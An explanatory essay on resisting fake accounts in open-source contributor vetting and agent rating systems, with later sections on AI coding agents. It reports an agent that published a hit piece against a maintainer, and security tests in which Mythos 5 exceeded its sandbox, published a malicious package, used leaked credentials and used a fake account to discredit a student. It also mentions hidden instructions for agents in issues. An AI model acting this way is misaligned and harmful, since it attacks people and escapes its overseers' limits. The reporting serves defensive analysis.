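When rosslazer announced his index of public Vouch files, chabad360 pointed out that nothing stops a person from creating a bunch of repositories just to farm a score, and that farming stars would make this worse. Suppose the index used the logarithm of each project's stars:

score = sum of log₁₀(stars) over all projects that vouch for the person

Someone with a vouch from one project with 50,000 stars scores 4.7. Someone who creates twenty projects, gets 100 stars for each and vouches for themselves in all of them scores 20 × 2 = 40. The same 100 false accounts can star all twenty projects, or a thousand, because one account can star any number of projects.

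| Who vouches | Adding up stars | Adding up log₁₀(stars) |
|---|---|---|
| One project with 50,000 stars | 50,000 | 4.7 |
| Twenty projects with 100 stars each, all owned by one person | 2,000 | 40 |
| A thousand projects with 100 stars each, all owned by one person | 100,000 | 2,000 |

The logarithm makes the attack cheaper, but adding up the stars themselves only means that the attacker needs more projects.

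The index could instead count only a person's strongest vouch. Extra projects would then not help an attacker, who would need a single project with tens of thousands of fake stars, which is more work and easier to notice. But honest contributors would also get no credit for a second or third vouch, even though vouches from several independent projects are good evidence.

### An open rating system for AI agents

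ERC-8004 is a standard for AI agents that sell services to people or to each other. Agents register on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, and anyone can post ratings of them there. The first registry opened on January 29, 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, comprising 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings.

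The registry bars an agent's owner and operator from rating it but enforces no other rule about who may. An owner can get around this by opening another wallet (a blockchain account) and posting the rating from there.

To find false reviewers, the researchers checked where each reviewer's wallet got its first money, since a new wallet needs a little to pay transaction fees. They flagged wallets with the same initial source of money as probably belonging to one party.

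| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as false | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of scored ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Share of rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

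Some flagged reviewers may be honest, since strangers can share a source of money, for example when a currency exchange sends many customers their first coins from one wallet. But in the largest groups, wallets also posted the same scores and labels on one agent after another, which looks automated. The purpose of the ratings is less clear. Where an agent had ratings from both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged ones had typically raised its score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, which doesn't fit a simple picture of owners promoting their own agents.

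Even a few false ratings can do a lot of damage, because the registry averages the ratings and accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with a given mean, one more rating can move it to any target:

rating needed = (n + 1) × target − n × mean

An agent with ten ratings that average 90 drops to zero after a single rating of −900. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but the attacker could then post several ratings of 100:

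ratings needed = n × (target − mean) / (100 − target)

An agent with ten ratings averaging 85 would need five more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed only one. Submitting one rating on Base would cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with payments on record had received $0.70.

The researchers recommend using the median instead of the mean, limiting the weight of each reviewer's ratings, and requiring proof that the reviewer dealt with the agent. On Base, only about 0.6 percent of ratings came with proof of payment. The nearest equivalent for contributors would be to count only vouches that point to a merged pull request. This would help somewhat, but a person who owns twenty projects can open and merge twenty pull requests, so the proof is useful only if the attacker doesn't control both the contributing account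 and the project.

An index that collects every VOUCHED.td file on GitHub has much the same weakness as the agent registry. It would also be harder to clean up, since opening a GitHub account requires no payment that researchers could trace.

### Why false identities defeat symmetric scores

Creating many false identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur. According to Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Douceur showed that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities can't prevent such attacks, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. GitHub issues all its accounts, so it could act as this authority, but having an account doesn't show that someone has no others.

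Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. According to Traupman, a system is symmetric if relabeling the participants doesn't change their reputations, so only the pattern of links between them matters.

In the PageRank example, Hugo had vouches from Atlas and Birch, while Jonas's only vouch came from his own project, Cobalt. Jonas can create false copies of Atlas, Birch, Gita, Hugo and Ines that vouch for each other exactly as the originals do. The false Hugo's place among the copies then matches the real Hugo's place among the originals, so a symmetric function has to give both the same score, and Jonas can send pull requests as the false Hugo. Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, uses this copying attack to show that a resistant system needs a seed, one or more accounts that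 everyone agrees to trust from the start.

When trust starts from a seed, meaning a chosen set of trusted accounts, duplicate accounts gain no trust unless someone connected to the seed vouches for one of them. Personalized PageRank uses a seed, as does a single project's Vouch file, which starts from the project's own maintainers.

Starting from trusted maintainers is not enough if newcomers can vouch for others. Suppose a project accepts everyone connected to its maintainers by any chain of vouches. An attacker who deceives one member can get one false account in, and that account can vouch for a thousand more. Limiting chain length rarely helps, because the first false account needs only one remaining step to bring in the others.

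### How Advogato limited the damage

Raph Levien designed a system that limits how many false accounts each mistake lets in. Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, had already used the mathematics of network flow to decide whether to trust a cryptographic key. Salon (2000) reported that reviewers kept rejecting Levien's papers because he had no hard evidence that his method worked. He also wanted a website for free software developers with less noise than the ones he knew, so he built Advogato, which opened in November 1999 and used his method to decide who belonged.

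Members certified each other as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site used the certifications to decide who could post articles. It did this in five steps:

1. The site's operator chooses the seed.
2. Each account gets a capacity, which is smaller the more certifications separate it from the seed. On Advogato the seed had 800, accounts one or two steps away had 200, and accounts three steps away had 50.
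3. Units of trust flow from the seed along the certifications. An account that receives trust keeps one unit and can pass on the rest, up to its capacity minus one.
4. A standard algorithm finds the routes that bring a unit to as many accounts as possible.
5. The site accepts every account that kept a unit.

Advogato ran this once for each level, ignoring certifications below that level, and gave each member the highest level at which it accepted them.

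Suppose the seed is Asha, with a capacity of 9. She has certified Rosa and Tomas, who each have a capacity of 4. An attacker deceives both of them into certifying false accounts. Asha keeps one unit and passes four each to Rosa and Tomas. Rosa keeps one and has three left, which can go to three false accounts directly, or to one false account that keeps a unit and passes two on. Either way, three false accounts get in through her, and three more through Tomas:

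(4 − 1) + (4 − 1) = 6

The site will accept at most six false accounts, no matter how many the attacker creates or how they certify each other. In general, the number of false accounts it accepts can't exceed the sum of (capacity − 1) over all the deceived members, because trust can reach a false account only through a deceived member.

Honest newcomers compete for the same units. If Rosa has also certified three students, the false accounts may take their places unless someone else has certified the students too. Levien tolerated this. Under his method, a new certification never reduces the total number of accepted accounts, but it can displace one that was already accepted.

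### A gap in the proof

Ruderman found a weakness in this limit while comparing Advogato with PageRank for a graduate course. Capacity depends on an account's distance from the seed, and an attacker can shorten that distance. Suppose the attacker deceives one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members with a capacity of 1. Judging by those capacities, at most 399 false accounts should get in. But the attacker has the first member certify a false account, which then certifies the other 400. They are now much closer to the seed, and in Ruderman's example their capacity rises to 25. The limit becomes

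400 × (25 − 1) + (400 − 1) = 9,999

This is only an upper limit, since an attacker could reach it only if enough trust flowed to those 400 members. Still, it is 25 times higher than the limit the proof seemed to establish. Ruderman adds in a blog post, *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, that the attacker's gain can grow with the square of the resources spent on the attack.

PageRank with trusted starting pages doesn't have this weakness, because Ruderman's limit for it uses scores from before the attack. If a random reader stops at each page with probability p, the false pages together can get at most (1/p − 1) times the pre-attack score of the deceived pages, or about 5.7 times with the usual p of 0.15. Ruderman concludes that Advogato's main advantage is that it gives a plain yes or no, which is convenient when a site has to decide whether someone may post.

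### What happened on Advogato

*Attack resistant trust metrics*, Levien's 2002 draft thesis, reports that after about 18 months the site had more than 1,000 active members and an extremely low level of trolling and spam. Levien rightly calls this evidence anecdotal, since there was no similar site without the method to compare it with, and it is unclear how many people tried to attack the site. It does show that members will certify each other by hand if they get something for it, in this case the right to post.

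The certifications themselves were less reliable. Someone registered as "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. Ruderman reports that the account was fake, yet by December 2004, 288 members had certified it as a Master, the fourth-highest number on the site. One of them had been reasonably sure that the account wasn't Stallman's but felt that he deserved the recognition. The fake account could then certify others.

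Levien's method limits how many false accounts get in through careless members, but it can't make members careful, and each careless member raises the limit.

Ruderman noticed that public certifications gave members a reason to be careful, since others could see whom they had certified, but members might also feel they had to rate their friends as Masters. Another feature used certifications to choose which members' diaries to show each reader, so members had a reason to certify people who wrote well, whatever their skill as programmers.

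### Favors, sold accounts and patience

Vouching for friends can turn into trading vouches. Prost notes that feedback between buyers and sellers on eBay was overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal. In his design for a scientific publishing network, one warning sign is an account that returns more than half of the recognition it receives. This test would sometimes flag honest people too, since two regular contributors to a small project may well have vouched for each other because they know each other's work.

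Bought accounts are harder to spot because their whole history is real. Prost predicts that buying an established identity would raise four of his ten reputation signals and lower only one, which compares recent behavior with long-term behavior, but he doesn't test this in his simulations. Cheng and colleagues have no category for sold accounts, so there is little evidence on how often people buy them to get code into projects. The evidence on stolen accounts is much stronger, as the attacks on npm maintainers showed.

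Prost ranks each account by its worst signal, to counter accounts that look good on most measures. If an account's signals are 95, 90 and 20, the average is about 68 but the minimum is 20, so an attacker gains nothing by raising the first two further. In simulations with artificial data, this rule made networks of false identities, rings of colluding accounts and floods of generated papers lose rank once they grew beyond a small scale. It also made honest accounts' ranks match the quality of their work less closely, because one poor signal could hold back a good researcher.

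None of these measures would have identified a patient attacker like Jia Tan before the xz backdoor appeared. Requiring a longer record makes this kind of attack take more effort, but honest newcomers have to wait just as long.

### Making vouchers answer for newcomers

Prost's design, MagMell, is meant to make people give something up each time they vouch. He has specified the system in detail but not built it. Researchers would publish without prior review, and other people's reactions would determine the researchers' reputations.

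Newcomers can join if a full member vouches for them and stakes some of the member's reputation for 52 weeks. If the newcomer is sanctioned during that time for using false identities or colluding, the member loses the stake. Each member can vouch for up to five people a year. Newcomers spend 26 weeks on probation, during which they can't vouch for anyone and can stake only small amounts of reputation on their assessments of other people's work. Reputation fades by 1 percent a week, so an achievement counts for half as much after about 69 weeks.

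The limit and the probation alone would slow an attacker without stopping them. Suppose one false account gets in today. After 26 weeks it vouches for five more, and after another 26 weeks each of those vouches for five. After two years there are at least

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

false accounts. The stake is what could break the chain, because each voucher has to have some reputation to lose. Prost has not yet decided how large it should be, and the deterrent depends mostly on that.

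The stake also changes what honest members do. If a member thinks a stranger has a 5 percent chance of turning out badly and the stake is 20 points, the member loses one point on average by vouching. Prost's vouching rules offer nothing in return if the newcomer does well. A sensible member would therefore vouch only for colleagues, which makes it harder for people nobody knows to get vouched for.

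Prost sees this danger and proposes other ways in. An institution can confirm a newcomer's identity, or a newcomer can enter without a voucher if at least two separate research communities recognize their work over 26 weeks. He also wants to publish how many newcomers each institution admits, so that others can see whether a few established ones control entry. He still lists slow entry for isolated researchers as an open risk.

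Probation is also meant to stop people with a bad record from starting again under a new name. This works only if a new account is worth less than a damaged one, so MagMell would start newcomers at about the 25th percentile. Honest newcomers would start there too, a drawback that Prost, following earlier research on online identities, considers unavoidable when people can choose new names freely.

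### Which of these safeguards Vouch has

Vouch has a trusted starting point, and by default the people it admits can't admit others. Fake accounts therefore can't vouch for each other, which prevents most of the attacks on open networks. Vouch lacks the other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Does Vouch have it? | Cost to honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted starting point | False accounts that vouch for each other | Yes, each project's own team | Newcomers depend on that team |
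| Only appointed people can vouch | Chains of false accounts | Yes, by default | Few people have to answer all the introductions |
| Penalty for the voucher | Careless and traded vouches | No | Members avoid vouching for strangers |
| Probation | Abuse soon after entry | No | Newcomers can do less at first |
| Expiry | Forgotten accounts that someone else takes over | No | People who take a break have to ask again |
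| Limit on vouches per member | Damage from one deceived or dishonest voucher | No | Active vouchers have to turn people away |

Penalties would be excessive for a permission that only lets someone open a pull request. A project could instead stop letting people vouch if several of the newcomers they admitted turned out to be bad contributors. It would need a record of who admitted whom, but a line in VOUCHED.td doesn't have to include the voucher's name. Maintainers could write the name in the space for the reason.

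Probation is easier because GitHub can cap each person's open pull requests. A project can set the cap at one and automatically exempt people after a few merges, so a newly vouched spammer can have only one pull request open at a time.

Letting vouches expire needn't create much work. A project could renew the vouch of anyone who had a change merged in the past year and remove the rest. Someone who bought or stole a dormant account would then have to introduce themselves to regain the vouch. This wouldn't help against the theft of an active account. A regular contributor who had been ill for a year would also lose their vouch, although one comment would restore it.

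Limits become more useful when projects share lists, because one dishonest project could otherwise get any number of people admitted to every project that imports its list. A project could accept at most 20 people from each imported list, much as Advogato gave each member a capacity. If attackers controlled two of its ten lists, they could get in at most 40 false accounts, however long they made those lists. But a large, careful project may have vouched for 500 people, and the importing project would have to choose 20 of them and turn away the other 480.

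## What a vouch for a person says about an agent's code

Vouches, scores and limits on imported lists all apply to accounts. An account may be run by someone who writes code by hand, someone who passes on an agent's output, or an agent working alone. Maintainers often can't tell which, and an account can suddenly change from one to another.

Bruno earned his vouch by fixing bugs for years, at perhaps two changes a month. Suppose he now lets an agent send 40 in a weekend without reading them. Vouch would still let them all through, even though the maintainers trusted him because they had seen how carefully he worked, and they have never seen how he supervises an agent.

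| How the pull request came about | Vouch's answer | Has a person on the sending side read the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Bruno writes it himself | vouched | yes |
| An agent writes it, and Bruno reviews and tests it | vouched | yes |
| Bruno forwards an agent's output unread | vouched | no |
| An agent works alone through Bruno's account | vouched | no |
| An agent has an ordinary account of its own | unknown | no |
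| An agent has a bot account | skips the check | not necessarily |

The vouch is still useful in the third and fourth cases. If the changes are bad, the maintainers know whom to ask, and Bruno has years of good standing to lose. But they can no longer infer much about the code from the vouch.

### A person who answers for each change

Every Linux kernel patch must include a "Signed-off-by" line from a named human, which certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that the sender has the right to submit the code. According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, agents must not add this line because only humans can legally certify this. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code, check that its license is compatible, and take full responsibility.

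It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting where kernel maintainers agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable and that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the agreement, offered to write it down but did not promise to enforce it.

A sign-off covers one patch, so Bruno would have to take responsibility 40 times instead of relying on one old vouch. But adding the line takes a second and doesn't prove he read the patch. An agent with access to his account could also add it in his name. The rule works mainly because developers who sign bad patches lose the trust of people they will need again. That penalty matters in the kernel community but hardly affects someone who opened an account last week.

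Other projects use similar rules without the formal certificate. According to *To Ban or not to Ban*, CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of servers, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code checker, don't want reviewing to become "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance". JabRef, a reference manager, forbids agents to write entire pull requests or automate their submission. It puts these rules in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that many coding agents read, so they help only if the agent reads and follows the file.

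### How much disclosure tells a reviewer

The Linux kernel project also asks for an "Assisted-by" tag on patches that AI tools helped write. The tag originally named the agent and the model version. On July 1, 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", for large language model, arguing that the names gave AI companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. A September copy of the kernel documentation uses the short form.

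Mark Brown, another kernel developer, recalled in the same discussion that the names were meant to help reviewers assess patches. But he wasn't sure whether the differences they saw came from the tools or from the skill of the people using them. If they came from the people's skill, knowing the person may still help a reviewer more than knowing the model.

A disclosure rule also needs a threshold for how much AI use contributors must disclose. According to LWN, kernel developers had not agreed on one in 2025, but one of them, Rostedt, suggested that contributors should disclose any algorithm an AI had created for them. This would exempt someone who used AI to complete a line or rename a variable.

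Contributors disclosed AI use early in only 13.9 percent of the slop pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied, and leaving out the two worst-hit projects changes that figure by less than 2.2 percentage points. The figure doesn't measure how often people disclose AI use in general, because the sample leaves out contributors who disclosed it and sent good work, and those who hid it successfully.

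Contributors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. The maintainers of Spec Kit, a toolkit for working with coding agents, want disclosure so that they know how much scrutiny a change needs, but more scrutiny means more work for the contributor and a greater risk of rejection. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers were more than twice as likely to say they would block a change while they had doubts about it if AI had written it than if a person had. A missing AI disclosure tag is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

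### Which bots skip the check

GitHub's cap on pull requests partly avoids the need for disclosure, because GitHub counts an agent's pull requests toward its user's limit. This works only when GitHub knows whose agent it is. An agent with its own ordinary account has its own limit, so an operator with ten such accounts has ten separate limits.

According to its README, Vouch exempts bots from its check, but this applies only to accounts that GitHub marks as bots, not to agents with ordinary accounts. Bot accounts usually belong to apps, which normally need a project's permission before they can open pull requests there, so most exempt bots are ones the maintainers chose to admit, such as Dependabot.

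The exemption is riskier when an approved bot acts on requests from strangers. AI SDK's agents, for example, turn users' issues into code. If a project with such agents used Vouch, someone nobody had vouched for could open an issue, and an exempt bot would submit the resulting pull request. The issue could also contain hidden instructions for the agent. The project could close this gap by also running Vouch's check on whoever opens an issue.

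### An agent whose operator nobody knew

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 at matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The pull request proposed a small speed improvement for an issue labeled as suitable for beginners. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed it because the account's website identified the account as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, and the project had meant the issue for human newcomers.

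The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping and linked to it from the closed pull request, adding "Judge the code, not the coder." Willison (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent later posted an apology but kept sending changes to other projects.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes 59 hours of activity by the account at regular intervals, day and night, with the attack appearing eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was running on its own. It doesn't show who had the idea for the attack, and Willison notes that an operator could easily have prompted it.

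The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder. The agent had standing instructions to find projects, write code and open pull requests, and the operator says they gave it little other guidance. They denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh believes this, but the operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

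If matplotlib had required a vouch, Vouch could have closed the pull request without a decision from Shambaugh. But the project would have had nobody to hold responsible. Denouncing crabby-rathbun would have blocked that account, but its anonymous operator could have opened another. Shambaugh also recognized the agent only because its profile and website revealed that it was one.

Asking the agent would not have settled who was responsible either. In a later comment, it claimed both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

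### Accounts that agents opened for themselves

In two security tests in 2026, agents went further and created the accounts they used. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported the first in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in an exercise that an outside partner had built. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

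The model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, for which it needed an email address. Registering an address required a phone number, and the model failed to find a way to pay for one. It then found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

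Nobody had vouched for the account, and PyPI did not ask for a vouch. The phone number requirement was an effective barrier, but PyPI also accepted an email address from a service that did not have this requirement. If a registry relies on email addresses to keep out false accounts, people can get around it by using the accepted email provider with the weakest checks.

The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic initially accepted this explanation, then concluded that the model had discounted considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the task with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where models also have safeguards that the test had switched off. But a project that asks contributors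 to explain their changes should not take an agent's fluent explanation as proof of what it is doing.

The second test, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), involved a forged endorsement. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately gave its agents internet access for a hacking exercise, which it ran 122 times. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account and sent malicious code to an open source project. According to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Willison, a second account posed as another human and endorsed the change.

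According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the attack and warned the maintainer that the code would install malware. The agent used its false account to discredit him, but the maintainer refused the change.

Vouch would have ignored the false endorser, just as it ignored Emil's comment, because the account had no role in the project. A strict gate is safer here than informal judgment, which an extra endorsement may influence. But the agent could have tried to get vouched for instead, and a maintainer reading an introduction has only a few sentences to judge by.

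### Proving that a person stands behind an account

Some researchers would require evidence that a human is involved. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, describes a system based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. It has three steps:

1. A person's wallet shows an official identity credential to an issuer.
2. The issuer gives the person a limited number of tokens, which it signs without seeing them, so that it can't recognize them later.
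3. The person's browser spends a token at each website that asks for one.

The website learns that a person with a credential vouches for the visitor, but not who the person is. If the limit is k visitors per person on each site, an attacker who wants 1,000 identities on a site needs at least 1,000/k people. This would make Sybil attacks much harder. Porcelli points out that the limit can't be enforced yet, because wallets would first have to restrict each person to one pseudonym with the issuer.

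The proof doesn't show that the person wrote or read anything. Porcelli's design deliberately lets programs act for people within each person's limit, so Bruno's 40 unread changes would pass. The design also has trouble stopping people from lending or selling their proofs. An earlier system, Idena, tested that its members were human, but some still rented out their accounts.

Privacy also conflicts with denouncing. In the version the new wallets would allow, a website couldn't link two visits by the same person, so a project couldn't recognize someone it had barred. Porcelli's ideal version would give each person one pseudonym per site for a fixed period. GitHub could then enforce a denouncement across all its projects, but only until the pseudonym changed. Projects on other sites couldn't use the denouncement, which defeats much of the purpose of sharing lists.

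World, a private company's system, depends on biometric data because it verifies people by scanning their irises. The company reports about 18 million verified users. Some other proposals rely on something scarce that a person already has, such as a phone number. Porcelli objects that such things cost an attacker no more than they cost an honest user. Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number, but a well-funded attacker could buy many.

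### Tying an agent to the person who runs it

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and operators liable. Such rules would address the matplotlib case more directly than proof of personhood, because a project would know whom to contact and whom to bar.

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) addresses the limits on what an outsider can check. A maintainer sees an account and a change, but not what the operator asked for, what limits they set, or whether something the agent read altered its task. Li and Xia propose attaching signed records to each action, showing who authorized it, for what task, and whether the authorization is still valid. For example, Bruno might sign a statement that his agent may fix a specific bug by Friday. Vouch could then, in principle, admit that change and reject the other 39.

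Li and Xia have not built the system, and they stress that a valid signature does not prove that a statement is true or that the record is complete. Bruno's signature would show that he authorized the work, not that he checked the result. Operators who want to hide could give their agents ordinary accounts and present them as people. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list standards for agent identity among the gaps and note that no central authority governs agents on the open internet. GitHub, however, could set rules for its own accounts.

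Publishing operators' names would also end the anonymity that many honest contributors rely on. Shambaugh had removed personal information from data brokers before the attack and says this helped prepare him for it. A platform could record who operates each agent without publishing the names, and apply a project's block to all of the operator's accounts. Contributors would then have to trust the platform with their identities.

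### A track record for the agent itself

Projects could also judge an agent by its own past work, as Vercel's team does with the agents it runs for AI SDK. Open ratings of agents have proved easy to fake, but an agent's record of merged and rejected changes is harder to invent. But this record is useful only if the agent stays the same.

The operator in the matplotlib case switched between models from several companies under one account name. The agent's personality file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learned. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5 each did so roughly 30 percent of the time. One version's record can therefore be a poor guide to the next, which may behave better or worse.

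A fair record would have to list the model version, instructions and tools, and restart when any of them changed substantially. Vercel can do this because it controls its agents. An outside project would have to trust the operator to report these details accurately, and the kernel's shortened tag no longer includes the model.

### Whether authorship will stop mattering

If agents keep improving, identity checking may come to seem like a distraction. Brown, in his column on the kernel, asks whether identifying AI-generated patches matters if quality is what developers really care about. The matplotlib agent made the same argument in its slogan, and bad code was not why Shambaugh closed its pull request. The attack that Demir stopped also gives this view some support, because he caught it by examining the code, while the attacker used a false account to try to exploit trust in people.

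The institute's own assessment is less reassuring, saying that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. As agents get better at writing useful code, they will probably also get better at hiding harmful code, which would give reviewers more reason to care who submitted it. Correct code also needs someone to maintain it. Even the maintainers of Oh My Zsh, who say they don't want to police tools, still want accountability.

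These arguments concern different things, so different evidence would settle them. To find out whether a human reader improves agents' code, researchers could follow merged changes for a year and count how many the maintainers had to revert. Suppose they reverted 5 percent of agent-written changes that the sender had reviewed and 7 percent of those that nobody on the sending side had read. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the study would need, in each group, about

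(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200 changes

If half the senders who claimed to have reviewed their changes had not, the first group's rate would rise to 6 percent and the study would need about 9,500 changes in each group. Instead of relying on these claims, researchers would do better to assign tasks at random, having the agent work alone on some and requiring a person to review and explain its work on others.

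Mark Brown's doubt about the kernel's tags suggests a way to test whether a vouch still means anything. Researchers could have several contributors use the same two models on similar tasks, then ask reviewers who don't know the sender or the model to judge the results. If reviewers accepted 80 percent of Bruno's changes with either model and 40 percent of another contributor's, the difference would come from the person, and vouching for Bruno would still make sense. If they accepted 80 percent of everyone's changes with the newer model and 40 percent with the older one, maintainers would learn more from knowing which model was used than from knowing that Bruno sent the change.
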